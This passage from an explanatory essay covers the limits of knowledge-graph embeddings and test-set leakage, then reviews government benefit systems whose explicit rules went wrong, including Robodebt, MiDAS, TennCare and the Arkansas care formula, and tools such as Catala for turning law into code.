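Here d is the distance, primes mark the corrupted triple, and γ is the margin by which the corrupted triple's distance should exceed the true one's. With a margin of 1, the true triple about Paris and the corrupted one about Lyon give a penalty of 1 + 0 − 0.28 = 0.72. To reduce it, the program shifts the vectors slightly. It may move not only Lyon but also France or "capital of", which changes the score of every other triple about France or about capitals.

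For FB15k, a test set with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, Bordes and colleagues used 50 numbers per vector, or about 810,000 in all. None of these numbers has a meaning a person could check, so people can't understand the embedding one part at a time, as they can with the triples it came from.

### Married couples at the same point

TransE's formula has a consequence that nobody would guess from reading the triples. Suppose Ann is married to Bob, and Bob is therefore married to Ann. If both triples fit exactly, then

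$$\mathbf h+\mathbf r=\mathbf t\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf t+\mathbf r=\mathbf h$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t. Ann and Bob therefore have the same vector as each other, as do the two people in every other married couple. Each person also gets a perfect score for being married to themselves.

Relations with several answers cause a similar problem. If a director made two films, the director's vector plus the vector for "directed" should equal each film's vector, which pushes the films towards the same point. Training does not require an exact fit, so a real model fits some triples poorly, and its users cannot easily tell which ones.

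Later models avoid the problem with symmetric relations. RotatE uses complex numbers and treats a relation as a rotation. "Married to" can be a half-turn, which takes Ann at 2 + i to Bob at −2 − i and, when repeated, back to Ann, so the two can have different vectors. DistMult, in contrast, treats every relation as symmetric. It multiplies the head, relation and tail numbers in each position and adds up the products, so swapping head and tail never changes the score, and "France is the capital of Paris" scores the same as "Paris is the capital of France". ComplEx corrects this by using complex numbers and flipping the sign of an entity's imaginary part when the entity is the tail.

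### Rules that the vectors cannot guarantee

An ontology editor can write a rule that every coach of a club is affiliated with the club, and the inference engine will apply it without exception. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert asked which rules an embedding can guarantee in this way. They set a cut-off score for each relation and counted a triple as true if its score passed. The pairs that satisfy a relation then form a region in space, and the rule about coaches holds if the region for "coaches" lies inside the region for "is affiliated with".

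A proof shows that DistMult, ComplEx and similar models can guarantee very few sets of rules. Suppose that playing for a club, coaching it and owning it each imply affiliation with it. For all three rules to hold, the model has to apply different cut-offs to the same underlying number to decide which relations hold. One relation must then include another, so that, for example, everyone who coaches a club also plays for it.

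Models that work by addition, like TransE, fail on a different set of rules:

1. Whoever is married to a wife is a husband.
2. Every wife has a husband who is married to her.
3. Nobody is both a husband and a wife.

Suppose also that the regions for husbands and wives are convex, meaning that any point between two members is also a member. Take any wife. By rule 2, adding some vector r to a husband leads to her. Adding r again leads from her to someone she is married to, who is a husband by rule 1. She is then halfway between two husbands, so she is also a husband, which rule 3 forbids. All three rules can therefore hold only if there are no wives.

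These proofs are strict in requiring the rules to hold for every possible vector, including those of entities added later. A trained model may happen to satisfy a rule for all its present entities, and a program can check whether it does. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also found a way to guarantee a large class of rules by letting each relation be any convex region. However, some knowledge bases would then need almost as many numbers per vector as they have entities. For a graph the size of Wikidata, that could be more than 100 million numbers per vector, so the guarantee may require giving up the compression that makes embeddings practical.

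### A test that a one-line rule could pass

For years, much of the apparent improvement in embeddings' link prediction came from a flaw in FB15k, a dataset that Bordes and colleagues had taken from a public graph called Freebase. Freebase stored many facts in both directions, such as that *A Room with a View* was directed by James Ivory and that James Ivory directed it. Bordes and colleagues removed some of these reversed relations but missed many. They then split the triples at random between training and testing, so a model often had to predict a triple after training on its reverse.

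*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) found that 70% of FB15k's test triples had their reverse in the training data. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) credits Toutanova and Chen with pointing out this overlap in 2015. A simple program that only looked for pairs of relations with mostly the same entities in reverse order put the right answer first 71.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best embedding. On WN18, a similar test set based on an English dictionary, the simple program scored 96.4% and the best embedding 94.6%.

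Toutanova and Chen made a new version, FB15k-237, without the redundant relations. Akrami and colleagues compared Hits@10 on the two versions:

| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| ComplEx | 83.2% | 42.3% |
| ConvE | 85.6% | 48.1% |
| RotatE | 88.1% | 53.2% |
| TuckER | 89.1% | 53.9% |
| AMIE (learns readable rules) | 88.1% | 47.7% |

ComplEx had beaten TransE by about 21 percentage points on FB15k but did worse than TransE on the new version. The score of the rule learner, AMIE, also fell, so the flaw had inflated its results as well as those of the embeddings. Anyone who read AMIE's rules could have seen that many of them only reversed a relation, whereas researchers using an embedding had to go back to the triples and count.

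Finding all such flaws is difficult even when the triples are readable. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) suggests that another test set, YAGO3-10, should be free of this leakage, because a program that only reverses relations does badly on it. But Akrami and colleagues found a different kind of redundancy in YAGO3-10, where "plays for" and "is affiliated to" link mostly the same players and teams. About half of the test triples had a duplicate in the training data.

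### Different answers from the same graph

Training depends on random choices, including the starting vectors and the corrupted triples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it produces a different model from the same graph. Two such models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual triples, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds and scored within one percentage point of a baseline model on Hits@10. For 8% to 39% of the test questions, depending on the method and test set, at least one model ranked the right answer in the top ten when the baseline did not, or the reverse. Pooling the scores of ten models cut these conflicts by 66% to 78% and usually improved accuracy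 slightly, but required training ten times as many models.

Zhu and colleagues looked only at the position of the right answer. Someone who uses a model to fill gaps doesn't know the right answer and sees the whole ranked list of answers, so Méroué and colleagues compared the lists. On FB15k-237, any two of five RotatE models with different seeds shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers, although the mean reciprocal rank barely changed between seeds. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no answer was in the top ten of all five models. All five gave the same top ten for 54 of 40,932 questions.

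For most methods, about 40% of the first-place answers changed with the seed. Training with the same seed on a different type of graphics processor had an effect of similar size. TransE was much steadier, keeping 80% to 100% of its first-place answers. But in the study by Zhu and colleagues, TransE had the most conflicts of any method on FB15k-237, so its apparent stability depends on what researchers measure.

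These results make debugging harder. Deleting a triple from a graph does not change an already trained embedding. The editor has to retrain the embedding, which may also change many unrelated predictions. To find out what the deletion did, the editor would have to train several models with the triple and several without it, then compare the two groups.

The same difficulty affects programs meant to explain predictions after they are made. Kelpie, for example, searches for a few training triples whose removal would overturn a prediction. Its developers tested the explanations by deleting those triples and retraining the model. This is a better test than asking people whether an explanation sounds plausible, but it needs a comparison with models retrained on the unchanged graph, because retraining alone would change some predictions. Even a successful explanation identifies triples that mattered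 but not the rule that connects them to the prediction.

Other researchers have looked for small changes to a graph that alter a chosen prediction. Zhu and colleagues mention two 2021 studies of such attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues. An attacker doesn't have to enter the false conclusion itself, so a person who reviews new triples one at a time might see nothing wrong.

The scores are also a poor guide to how far to trust an answer. In *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025), Zhu, Potyka and colleagues warn that a lower-ranked answer isn't necessarily less likely to be true. Their method instead returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. A large set means the prediction is uncertain. An auditor can then know the overall error rate, but not which answers are wrong.

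### Rules that people can read, by the million

Some programs fill gaps with explicit rules that they learn from the graph. AnyBURL, one of the best known, follows random paths through the graph and replaces the particular entities with variables. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, give this example of a rule:

$$\text{speaks}(A,C)\leftarrow \text{livesIn}(A,B),\ \text{isSpokenIn}(C,B)$$

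Suppose a rule predicts that people speak the languages of the country they live in. If it predicts 100 pairs of a person and a language, and the graph already contains 80 of them, the rule has a confidence of 0.8, and each of its new predictions gets that score. If several rules predict the same answer, the highest score counts. A user who asks why the program predicts that Bob speaks Dutch can therefore see the rule, its confidence, and the two triples it used, which state that Bob lives in the Netherlands and that Dutch is a language of the Netherlands.

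AnyBURL's rules are also easier to check one at a time than the museum's. Each prediction comes from a single rule applied to triples already in the graph, so rules don't form long chains unless somebody adds the predictions to the graph and runs the program again. If an editor deletes the triple that records where Bob lives, a program can list every prediction that used it. The confidence of some rules may also change, but anyone can recalculate it.

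How much this reduces accuracy depends on the graph. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained twelve methods with up to 20 seeds each. These are the average mean reciprocal ranks for five of the methods. WN18RR is WN18 without most of its reversed relations, and CoDEx-S comes from Wikidata.

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
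| ComplEx | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| NBFNet (neural network that follows paths) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| AMIE (rules) | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

AnyBURL came close to ComplEx on WN18RR but was well behind on the other two. The comparison may be unfair to the rule learners, because they ran with default settings, while most of the embeddings used settings that other researchers had tuned. In earlier experiments by Akrami and colleagues, AMIE scored 0.308 on FB15k-237, well above the 0.20 here and not far below the best embedding's 0.355.

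AMIE also makes no random choices, so it learns the same rules from the same graph every time. NBFNet's results varied widely between runs. Picking the best of its 20 models for each question would raise its score on FB15k-237 from 0.41 to 0.58. About a third of the questions in each test set were too hard for every model of every method, possibly because the graphs don't contain the information needed to answer them.

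According to Eiter and colleagues, rule learners often produce millions of rules, and no expert could realistically review them all. At one minute per rule, a million rules would take more than eight years of full-time work. Many would also be hard to judge, since a rule with a confidence of 0.3 is expected to be wrong most of the time.

An auditor can divide the work by relation, because only rules that conclude something about a relation can answer questions about it. Someone who cares only about which drugs treat which diseases can ignore the rules that conclude where people live. Eiter and colleagues are studying whether it is better to discard the weaker rules after learning or to stop learning earlier. Either would leave fewer rules to read, but a lost rule may have been the only one that gave the right answer to some question.

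### Models that consult the graph

Some newer systems, such as NBFNet, use the graph directly when they answer, instead of relying only on vectors from earlier training. Graph foundation models such as ULTRA go further, since one network trained on several graphs can be applied to others, including graphs with entities and relations that were not in the training data. In these systems, a deleted triple stops affecting answers at once, without retraining. The network still combines the remaining triples using learned weights, so an auditor has no list of rules to read.

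Language models can also retrieve triples and use them to write an answer, as with Wikimedia Deutschland's search tool for Wikidata. The University of Stuttgart's *New Developments in Reasoning Over Incomplete Knowledge Graphs* describes GMeLLo, a system from 2024 that joins a language model to a graph so that people can update its facts quickly. It did better than competing methods on questions that took several steps to answer when many facts had changed.

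With such a system, a user can read the retrieved triples, correct a false one and ask again. This restores part of what embeddings lost, but the user can't be sure that the model based its answer on those triples rather than on something it learned in training. Also giving the model a set of learned rules may not help, since Eiter and colleagues note that language models tend to do worse when their input contains too many rules.

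## Government benefit and fraud systems whose written rules went wrong

Governments use systems of explicit rules to decide who gets unemployment pay, food aid or medical care, and who must repay benefits. Officials turn legislation, which anyone can read, into instructions, and programmers turn the instructions into code. Most of these systems do not learn from data, so each decision follows from rules that people wrote. Several have still charged people with debts they did not owe, accused them of fraud or taken away their care, sometimes for years.

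### A year's pay divided by 26

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office also had records of their wages, but only as totals for longer periods, usually a year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme checked the income people had reported. A program spread each person's yearly wage evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

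Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight. Then her job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (figures invented for the example), her debt in dollars is

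$$13\times 0.5\times(1{,}000-100)=5{,}850$$

She owes nothing. The method is right for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. An expert who advised the later inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that students were a particular problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement with the victims. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

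This system is easier to predict than nearly all of those described so far, because anyone who knows the rule and a person's pay can work out the false debt by hand.

### The officials who read the rule

Officials worked it out months before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. Human Services was getting about 260,000 mismatches a year between tax records and reported income, but only had enough staff to investigate the 30,000 riskiest. Averaging was expected to handle the rest automatically and save about A$1 billion over four years.

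The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what happened next from emails and testimony. In October 2014 Human Services presented the idea to Social Services. One official thought it laughable and another wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services. On 7 November a policy adviser at Social Services wrote that the calculation did not comply with the law, which required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. The adviser added that some debts would be too high and that the department could not defend them before a tribunal. On 18 December a departmental lawyer agreed, more cautiously, that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

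This case clearly passes the audit test, because an adviser who knew the statute identified the fault from a short description of the rule before it harmed anyone. An officer at Human Services had read the law differently in late October, concluding that it allowed averaging although current policy did not.

Human Services also tried the method on old records, and 94% of the cases for 2010–11 produced a debt. The test did not measure how many of those debts people owed. Somebody filled in a checklist on the last page of a draft of the proposal, answering that the legal risk had been assessed and that the scheme did not need legislation. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about either the draft or the checklist.

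In 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman could understand the rule, but had received the 2014 legal advice with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since then.

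In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The government then cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, the most powerful type of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, acknowledges this finding.

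In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and said that a "stuff-up" is usually more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered much more about who had known what, and the victims' lawyers appealed against the first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth an additional A$475 million, on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

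The anti-corruption investigation, which also ended in 2026, found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet document and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Nobody was referred to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

### Thirty years of the wrong sum

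Australia had another unlawful way of calculating income, which lasted much longer and attracted far less attention. People's pay periods often did not match the fortnights they had to report on, so staff used "income apportionment", which spread the amount on a payslip over the days it covered. Suppose a man works for one day and earns A$280, and his payslip covers 14 days, half of them in the next reporting fortnight. Apportionment moves A$140 into that next fortnight, although he did not work in it.

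The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that staff calculated more than 5.3 million debts in this way between the early 1990s and 2020. The debts totalled A$4.31 billion, with a median of A$330, and affected almost three million people. In a sample that the department rechecked, it had charged 64% of people too much and 29% too little.

The Ombudsman found apportionment unlawful in 2023 and described the department's view of the law as "incorrect" but "genuinely held". A large number of staff had used this simple written rule for almost thirty years, and their employer had misunderstood the law behind it. The case is evidence that people can read a rule honestly and still miss an error in it, whereas Robodebt's history might suggest that honesty about readable rules is enough.

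The government changed the law rather than recalculate everything. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) explains that the bill made the old calculations valid retrospectively, set up a scheme to resolve affected debts, and waived about 1.2 million small debts. The bill became law in late 2025. Similarly, Wikidata's editors often resolved a violation by deleting the constraint and leaving the data unchanged.

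### From statute to code

In Colorado, programmers made errors when they turned benefits law into code. The Colorado Benefits Management System replaced several older systems in 2004 and handles a dozen groups of benefits, including Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and food aid. The law professor Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that did not exist in federal or state law. Another made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars.

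These errors were in individual rules, whereas the museum's rules about guide dogs went wrong only in combination. A lawyer who compared the cancer rule with the statute would have seen the mistake without knowing the other rules. But the people who knew the law did not write the code, and the caseworkers who used the system saw its screens but not its rules. Citron argues that the programmers were in effect making new law, without the public notice and comment that American agencies must normally provide. She recommends that agencies publish the code and test it on hypothetical cases before they use it.

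People who lost benefits were the first to notice the problems. NCLEJ, an American legal charity that helped to bring the case, reports that plaintiffs sued in August 2004 over the premature launch of Colorado's benefits system (CBMS), won an emergency order within months and won a settlement in January 2008. Even so, the problems have lasted for two decades. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens, and that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors with food aid. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a brief by campaigners, cites a 2023 audit of people who were refused benefits because they had not provided information. The state had never told more than 85% of them what information it wanted.

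Correct code can also become wrong when the law changes. Australia requires many unemployed people to attend appointments and apply for jobs, and a largely automated system penalises those who don't. Until 2022, the department had to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law so that officials could choose whether to do so, after considering the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the computer continued to cancel payments as before, and that it did so unlawfully to 964 people.

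The amendment replaced a duty to cancel with a discretion. This changed the text only slightly, but it made a large difference for a program. A computer can apply the rule "If the person has no excuse, cancel", but a person has to make the decision if the rule is "If the person has no excuse, consider whether to cancel".

One agency wrote the system's policy and another made the payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that they had not consulted each other enough while drafting the amendment. Both agencies had staff who checked the quality of decisions, but neither group found the error. A checker whose instructions are as out of date as the program will see a wrong decision as correct.

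The department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, but the system then cancelled payments for another 45 people under a different section of the same act. The department did not pause those cancellations until September. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* quotes a review in which the consulting firm Deloitte called the system "increasingly unstable". According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), more than 640,000 people a month were subject to the system's requirements in late 2024.

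### Dozens of ways to qualify

Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced a new computer system, TEDS, to determine who was eligible. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explains that a person can qualify through any of dozens of categories, each with its own conditions. The state therefore has to check all the other categories before it ends the coverage of someone who no longer fits their current one.

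Some of the categories depend on events from decades ago. One, called "Pickle" after a congressman, helps people who once received both Social Security (the national pension and disability scheme) and Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a payment for poor people who are old or disabled). Social Security rises with the cost of living, and the increases may push someone's income above the SSI limit, so that they lose Medicaid too. The law requires the state to ignore any increases since the person lost SSI when deciding whether the person qualifies for Medicaid.

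Suppose the income limit is $900 a month and a man gets $1,100 from Social Security, of which $300 comes from increases since he lost SSI. The state should count only $800, so he qualifies. A program can apply the rule correctly only if it has a record that he used to receive SSI, and when. Without that record, it will count the full $1,100 and find him ineligible, even though the rule itself contains no error.

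The court found that TEDS had failed to consider every category consistently because of "programming errors and design defects". TEDS had also not used necessary information that TennCare had, even when that information was missing from TEDS itself. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* reports that the system also failed to load the right data and put people in the wrong households. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* (2024) reports that one of the plaintiffs lost coverage through mistakes made when the state moved its records from the old system, and that a TennCare official conceded there had been "some design errors".

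TennCare's letters told people that the program had considered every category, every rule and all the facts, a claim the court called misleading. The letters cited a 95-page set of regulations as their legal basis. Readers had to guess which pages mattered, and could not learn from any of them that the program had skipped a category. By contrast, Cyc's 16-page chemistry explanations were tedious, but they contained the steps that led to the answer.

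The plaintiffs needed a lawsuit that began in 2020 and a trial in 2023 to establish what had happened, and they did not win on every point. The judge wrote that TennCare had "sat on its hands for months" before repairing errors that affected the whole system, as the Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reports.

### Care hours and a missing diagnosis

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person should get. After that, they filled in a questionnaire, and a program applied a formula to the answers to sort people into groups with fixed hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Her allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why.

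One reasonable argument for a formula is that two people with the same needs should get the same hours whichever nurse visits them. But the program did not apply the formula as its designers had intended. The court case revealed that the software company had used a version that left out diabetes and had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. Lecher reports that the cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

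A nurse who saw a patient with cerebral palsy lose 24 hours of care might suspect that something was wrong, but she couldn't tell a coding error from a harsh policy without seeing the rules. The patients' lawyer had to learn how the formula worked to challenge it. He also found absurd inputs, such as an assessor's record that a patient had no foot problems, because the patient was an amputee.

In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula, because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. But a federal official told the state that it could not go back to letting nurses allocate the hours at their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

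Arkansas therefore adopted another system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who defeated the first one, describes it as technically simpler but still algorithmic. The new system classed 30% of the people in the scheme as entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers say they warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Making rules simpler and easier to read doesn't necessarily make them less harsh or more lawful.

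### Accused by default

Michigan had already made the same error as Robodebt. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims and could impose penalties without human involvement. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided automatically and found that 93% of the decisions were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

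The state also reviewed cases in which its staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 such cases, or 47.5%. This is much lower than 93%, but nearly half the accusations still failed despite staff involvement. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.

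In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and was then out of work for seven appeared to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven for which they claimed benefit. This averaging led to debts in Australia and fraud findings in Michigan. The federal labor department later disallowed the practice. When Michigan finished its review in August 2017, it had reversed about 44,000 of 62,000 fraud findings and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

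People had little chance to correct these errors. They had 30 days to contest a finding, after which they could lose up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds (Michigan Public, 2016). The state's auditor found that many had never received a notice. Only 8% of the findings that people appealed were upheld.

Robodebt put people in the same position. In the scheme's early years, people received questions about income going back to 2010–11, and many no longer had their payslips. If they sent nothing, the scheme kept using their averaged income. Cyc also draws conclusions from missing entries, but in a benefit system a missing payslip or an unopened letter leads to a debt.

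This rule about silence matters as much as the averaging. If the department had dropped every case in which its only evidence was the average, the same arithmetic would have produced letters but few debts. Someone who checked only how the program calculated income would have missed the rule.

In the Netherlands, a harsh written rule and a learned model together harmed parents who received a childcare allowance from the tax authority. The authority read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. A parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, so a missing €100 could create a debt of €10,000. This rule was explicit, and lawyers could and did argue against it.

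The authority also used a model, trained on past cases, to decide whose claims to examine. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who examined a high-scoring claim were not told why it had scored highly. Once the model had helped to bring parents under suspicion, the written rule determined how much they had to repay. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

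### Who could have found the faults earlier

| System | Who could read the working rules | What brought the fault to light | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials in two departments | Internal advice in 2014, then legal challenges | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| Income apportionment | Benefit staff | Ombudsman's investigation in 2023 | Early 1990s to 2020 |
| Job seeker cancellations | Two agencies | The policy department itself | April 2022 to July 2024 |
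| Colorado's CBMS | The state and its contractors | People who lost benefits, and their lawyers | 2004 to the present, with corrections |
| Arkansas's care formula | The state and its contractors | Evidence in a lawsuit | 2016 to May 2018 |
| MiDAS's automatic decisions | The state and its contractors | Appeals, audits and a state review | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Tennessee's TEDS | The state and its contractors | A lawsuit that began in 2020 | March 2019 onwards |

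Robodebt's fault was the only one found before anyone was harmed, and that warning had no effect. In the other cases, somebody had to notice a wrong result or go back to the law, and then find the rule responsible. People debugged INTERNIST-1 the same way, but Jack Myers tested it on stored cases, whereas the states were in effect testing their programs on the people who depended on them.

In each organisation, lawyers advised on the statute, programmers tested the code, and quality teams reviewed how staff had handled cases. But usually nobody had the job of working out what a few hundred realistic claimants should get by law and comparing this with what the system gave them. Including a claimant with six months of work would have exposed Robodebt, and including one with cerebral palsy might have exposed the error in Arkansas.

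The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that a public body audit automated decisions, including their fairness and technical workings. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated systems work, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms.

### What outsiders can do with the rules

The best argument for explicit rules is what happened after outsiders got hold of them. Murphy was able to declare exactly which Robodebt decisions were invalid. In plain words, a debt was invalid if all of these were true:

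- The benefit depended on the person's fortnightly income.
- The government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they reported.
- It based this assumption on an average of tax office data for a longer period.
- It had no other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that the person's pay was steady.

This declaration is itself a readable rule that officials could apply to hundreds of thousands of files. Michigan's agency could also sort its reversals by cause and report that averaging caused 72% of them. With a learned model, a court might prove that the results were discriminatory or too often wrong, but it would be much harder to identify the step that made a particular decision wrong.

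Outsiders can also test a system whose code they can't see, as long as the law is public. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic did this in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2020), which examines an online tool that tells households whether they are likely to qualify for benefits. They generated imaginary households from census data and used a program to enter each one into the tool and record the answer. They then wrote their own version of the eligibility rules in code and looked for households for which its answers differed from the tool's. They found major errors, each with an example anyone could reproduce.

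The method comes close to a real audit because it covers many kinds of household and can run before a tool goes into use. But it can't find an error that both versions share, such as when the auditors misread the law in the same way as the tool's programmers. Income apportionment might well have passed, since an auditor would naturally have taken the rule from the department's guidance.

Some governments now publish parts of their rules as code. OpenFisca, a free program that began in France in 2011, represents taxes and benefits as formulas, one for each quantity, such as a household's housing allowance. It stores amounts that change, such as income limits, separately, with the date each value takes effect. Anybody can run the calculation for an invented family or change a limit to see who would gain or lose, so people can predict what a set of rules will do without holding all of them in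 mind. Somebody still has to notice when the law changes and enter the new formula.

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, is designed to prevent errors in translating law into code. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and put the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. A reviewer can then check each paragraph against its code, as someone needed to do for Colorado's 900 wrong rules.

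Laws often give a general rule in one article and an exception several pages later. Catala therefore has a special form for exceptions:

$$\langle e_1,\dots,e_n \mid c :- v\rangle$$

Here v is the general result, c is the condition for it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. If no exception applies and c is true, the result is v. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces v. If two apply, the program stops and reports a conflict instead of choosing one. For example, French families generally get family allowance from their second child, but those in the overseas departments get it from their first. The programmer can write this exception next to the article that creates it, without rewriting the general rule.

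When Merigoux and colleagues translated the French rules for family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation, which is a good result for a first trial. It is less clear how much Catala would have helped in the other cases. In Robodebt, it would have placed the averaging code directly beneath the law about fortnightly income, making the mismatch hard to miss, but the key officials already had a memo about it. In Tennessee, even a perfect translation of the Pickle rule would still have needed the missing records.

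### Eighty hours a month

American states are now building new eligibility rules into these systems, in some cases with the same contractors. A federal law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. States must enforce this requirement by 1 January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time.

The main rule is short, but the exemptions are harder to put into code. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", for instance, so each state has to decide which diagnoses in its records count as frailty and what to do about people whose illness isn't in the records. Arkansas made this kind of mistake with cerebral palsy.

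Arkansas has also tried a work requirement before. In 2018 about 18,000 people there lost Medicaid within months, before a federal court stopped the requirement. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed the people it applied to and reported in 2019 that more than 95% already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or did not know how to report their hours, and the state's reporting website closed at nine every night.

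The new law includes safeguards against some of this. States must use data they already have, such as payroll records, before they ask people for proof, and must give them 30 days to respond before ending their coverage. A person can meet the requirement by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, and seasonal workers may average their income over six months. A farm worker who earns $3,600 in two months and nothing in the next four counts as earning $600 a month and keeps their coverage. Robodebt used the same arithmetic, but here the legislature wrote the averaging into the law, and it works in the person's favour.

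## Large software codebases and computer-checked proofs

Source code is probably the explicit text that people have studied most closely, and millions of people read it for a living. Like a knowledge base, a program consists of short statements that a trained person can read one at a time. Good code also has names that describe what each part does, comments that explain why, tests, and a history of who changed what. Large codebases are therefore a good place to check whether all this is enough to make a very large system understandable as a whole.

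The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and Android phones, had more than 43 million lines of code in July 2026, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Someone who read one line every ten seconds would need about 60 years of full-time work to finish it. They would also keep falling further behind, because a new version comes out about every ten weeks. They would read 144,000 lines in that time, while an average version adds 400,000, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. However, more than half of the code is drivers, each for a particular type of hardware, and a developer who works on one driver can ignore nearly all the others.

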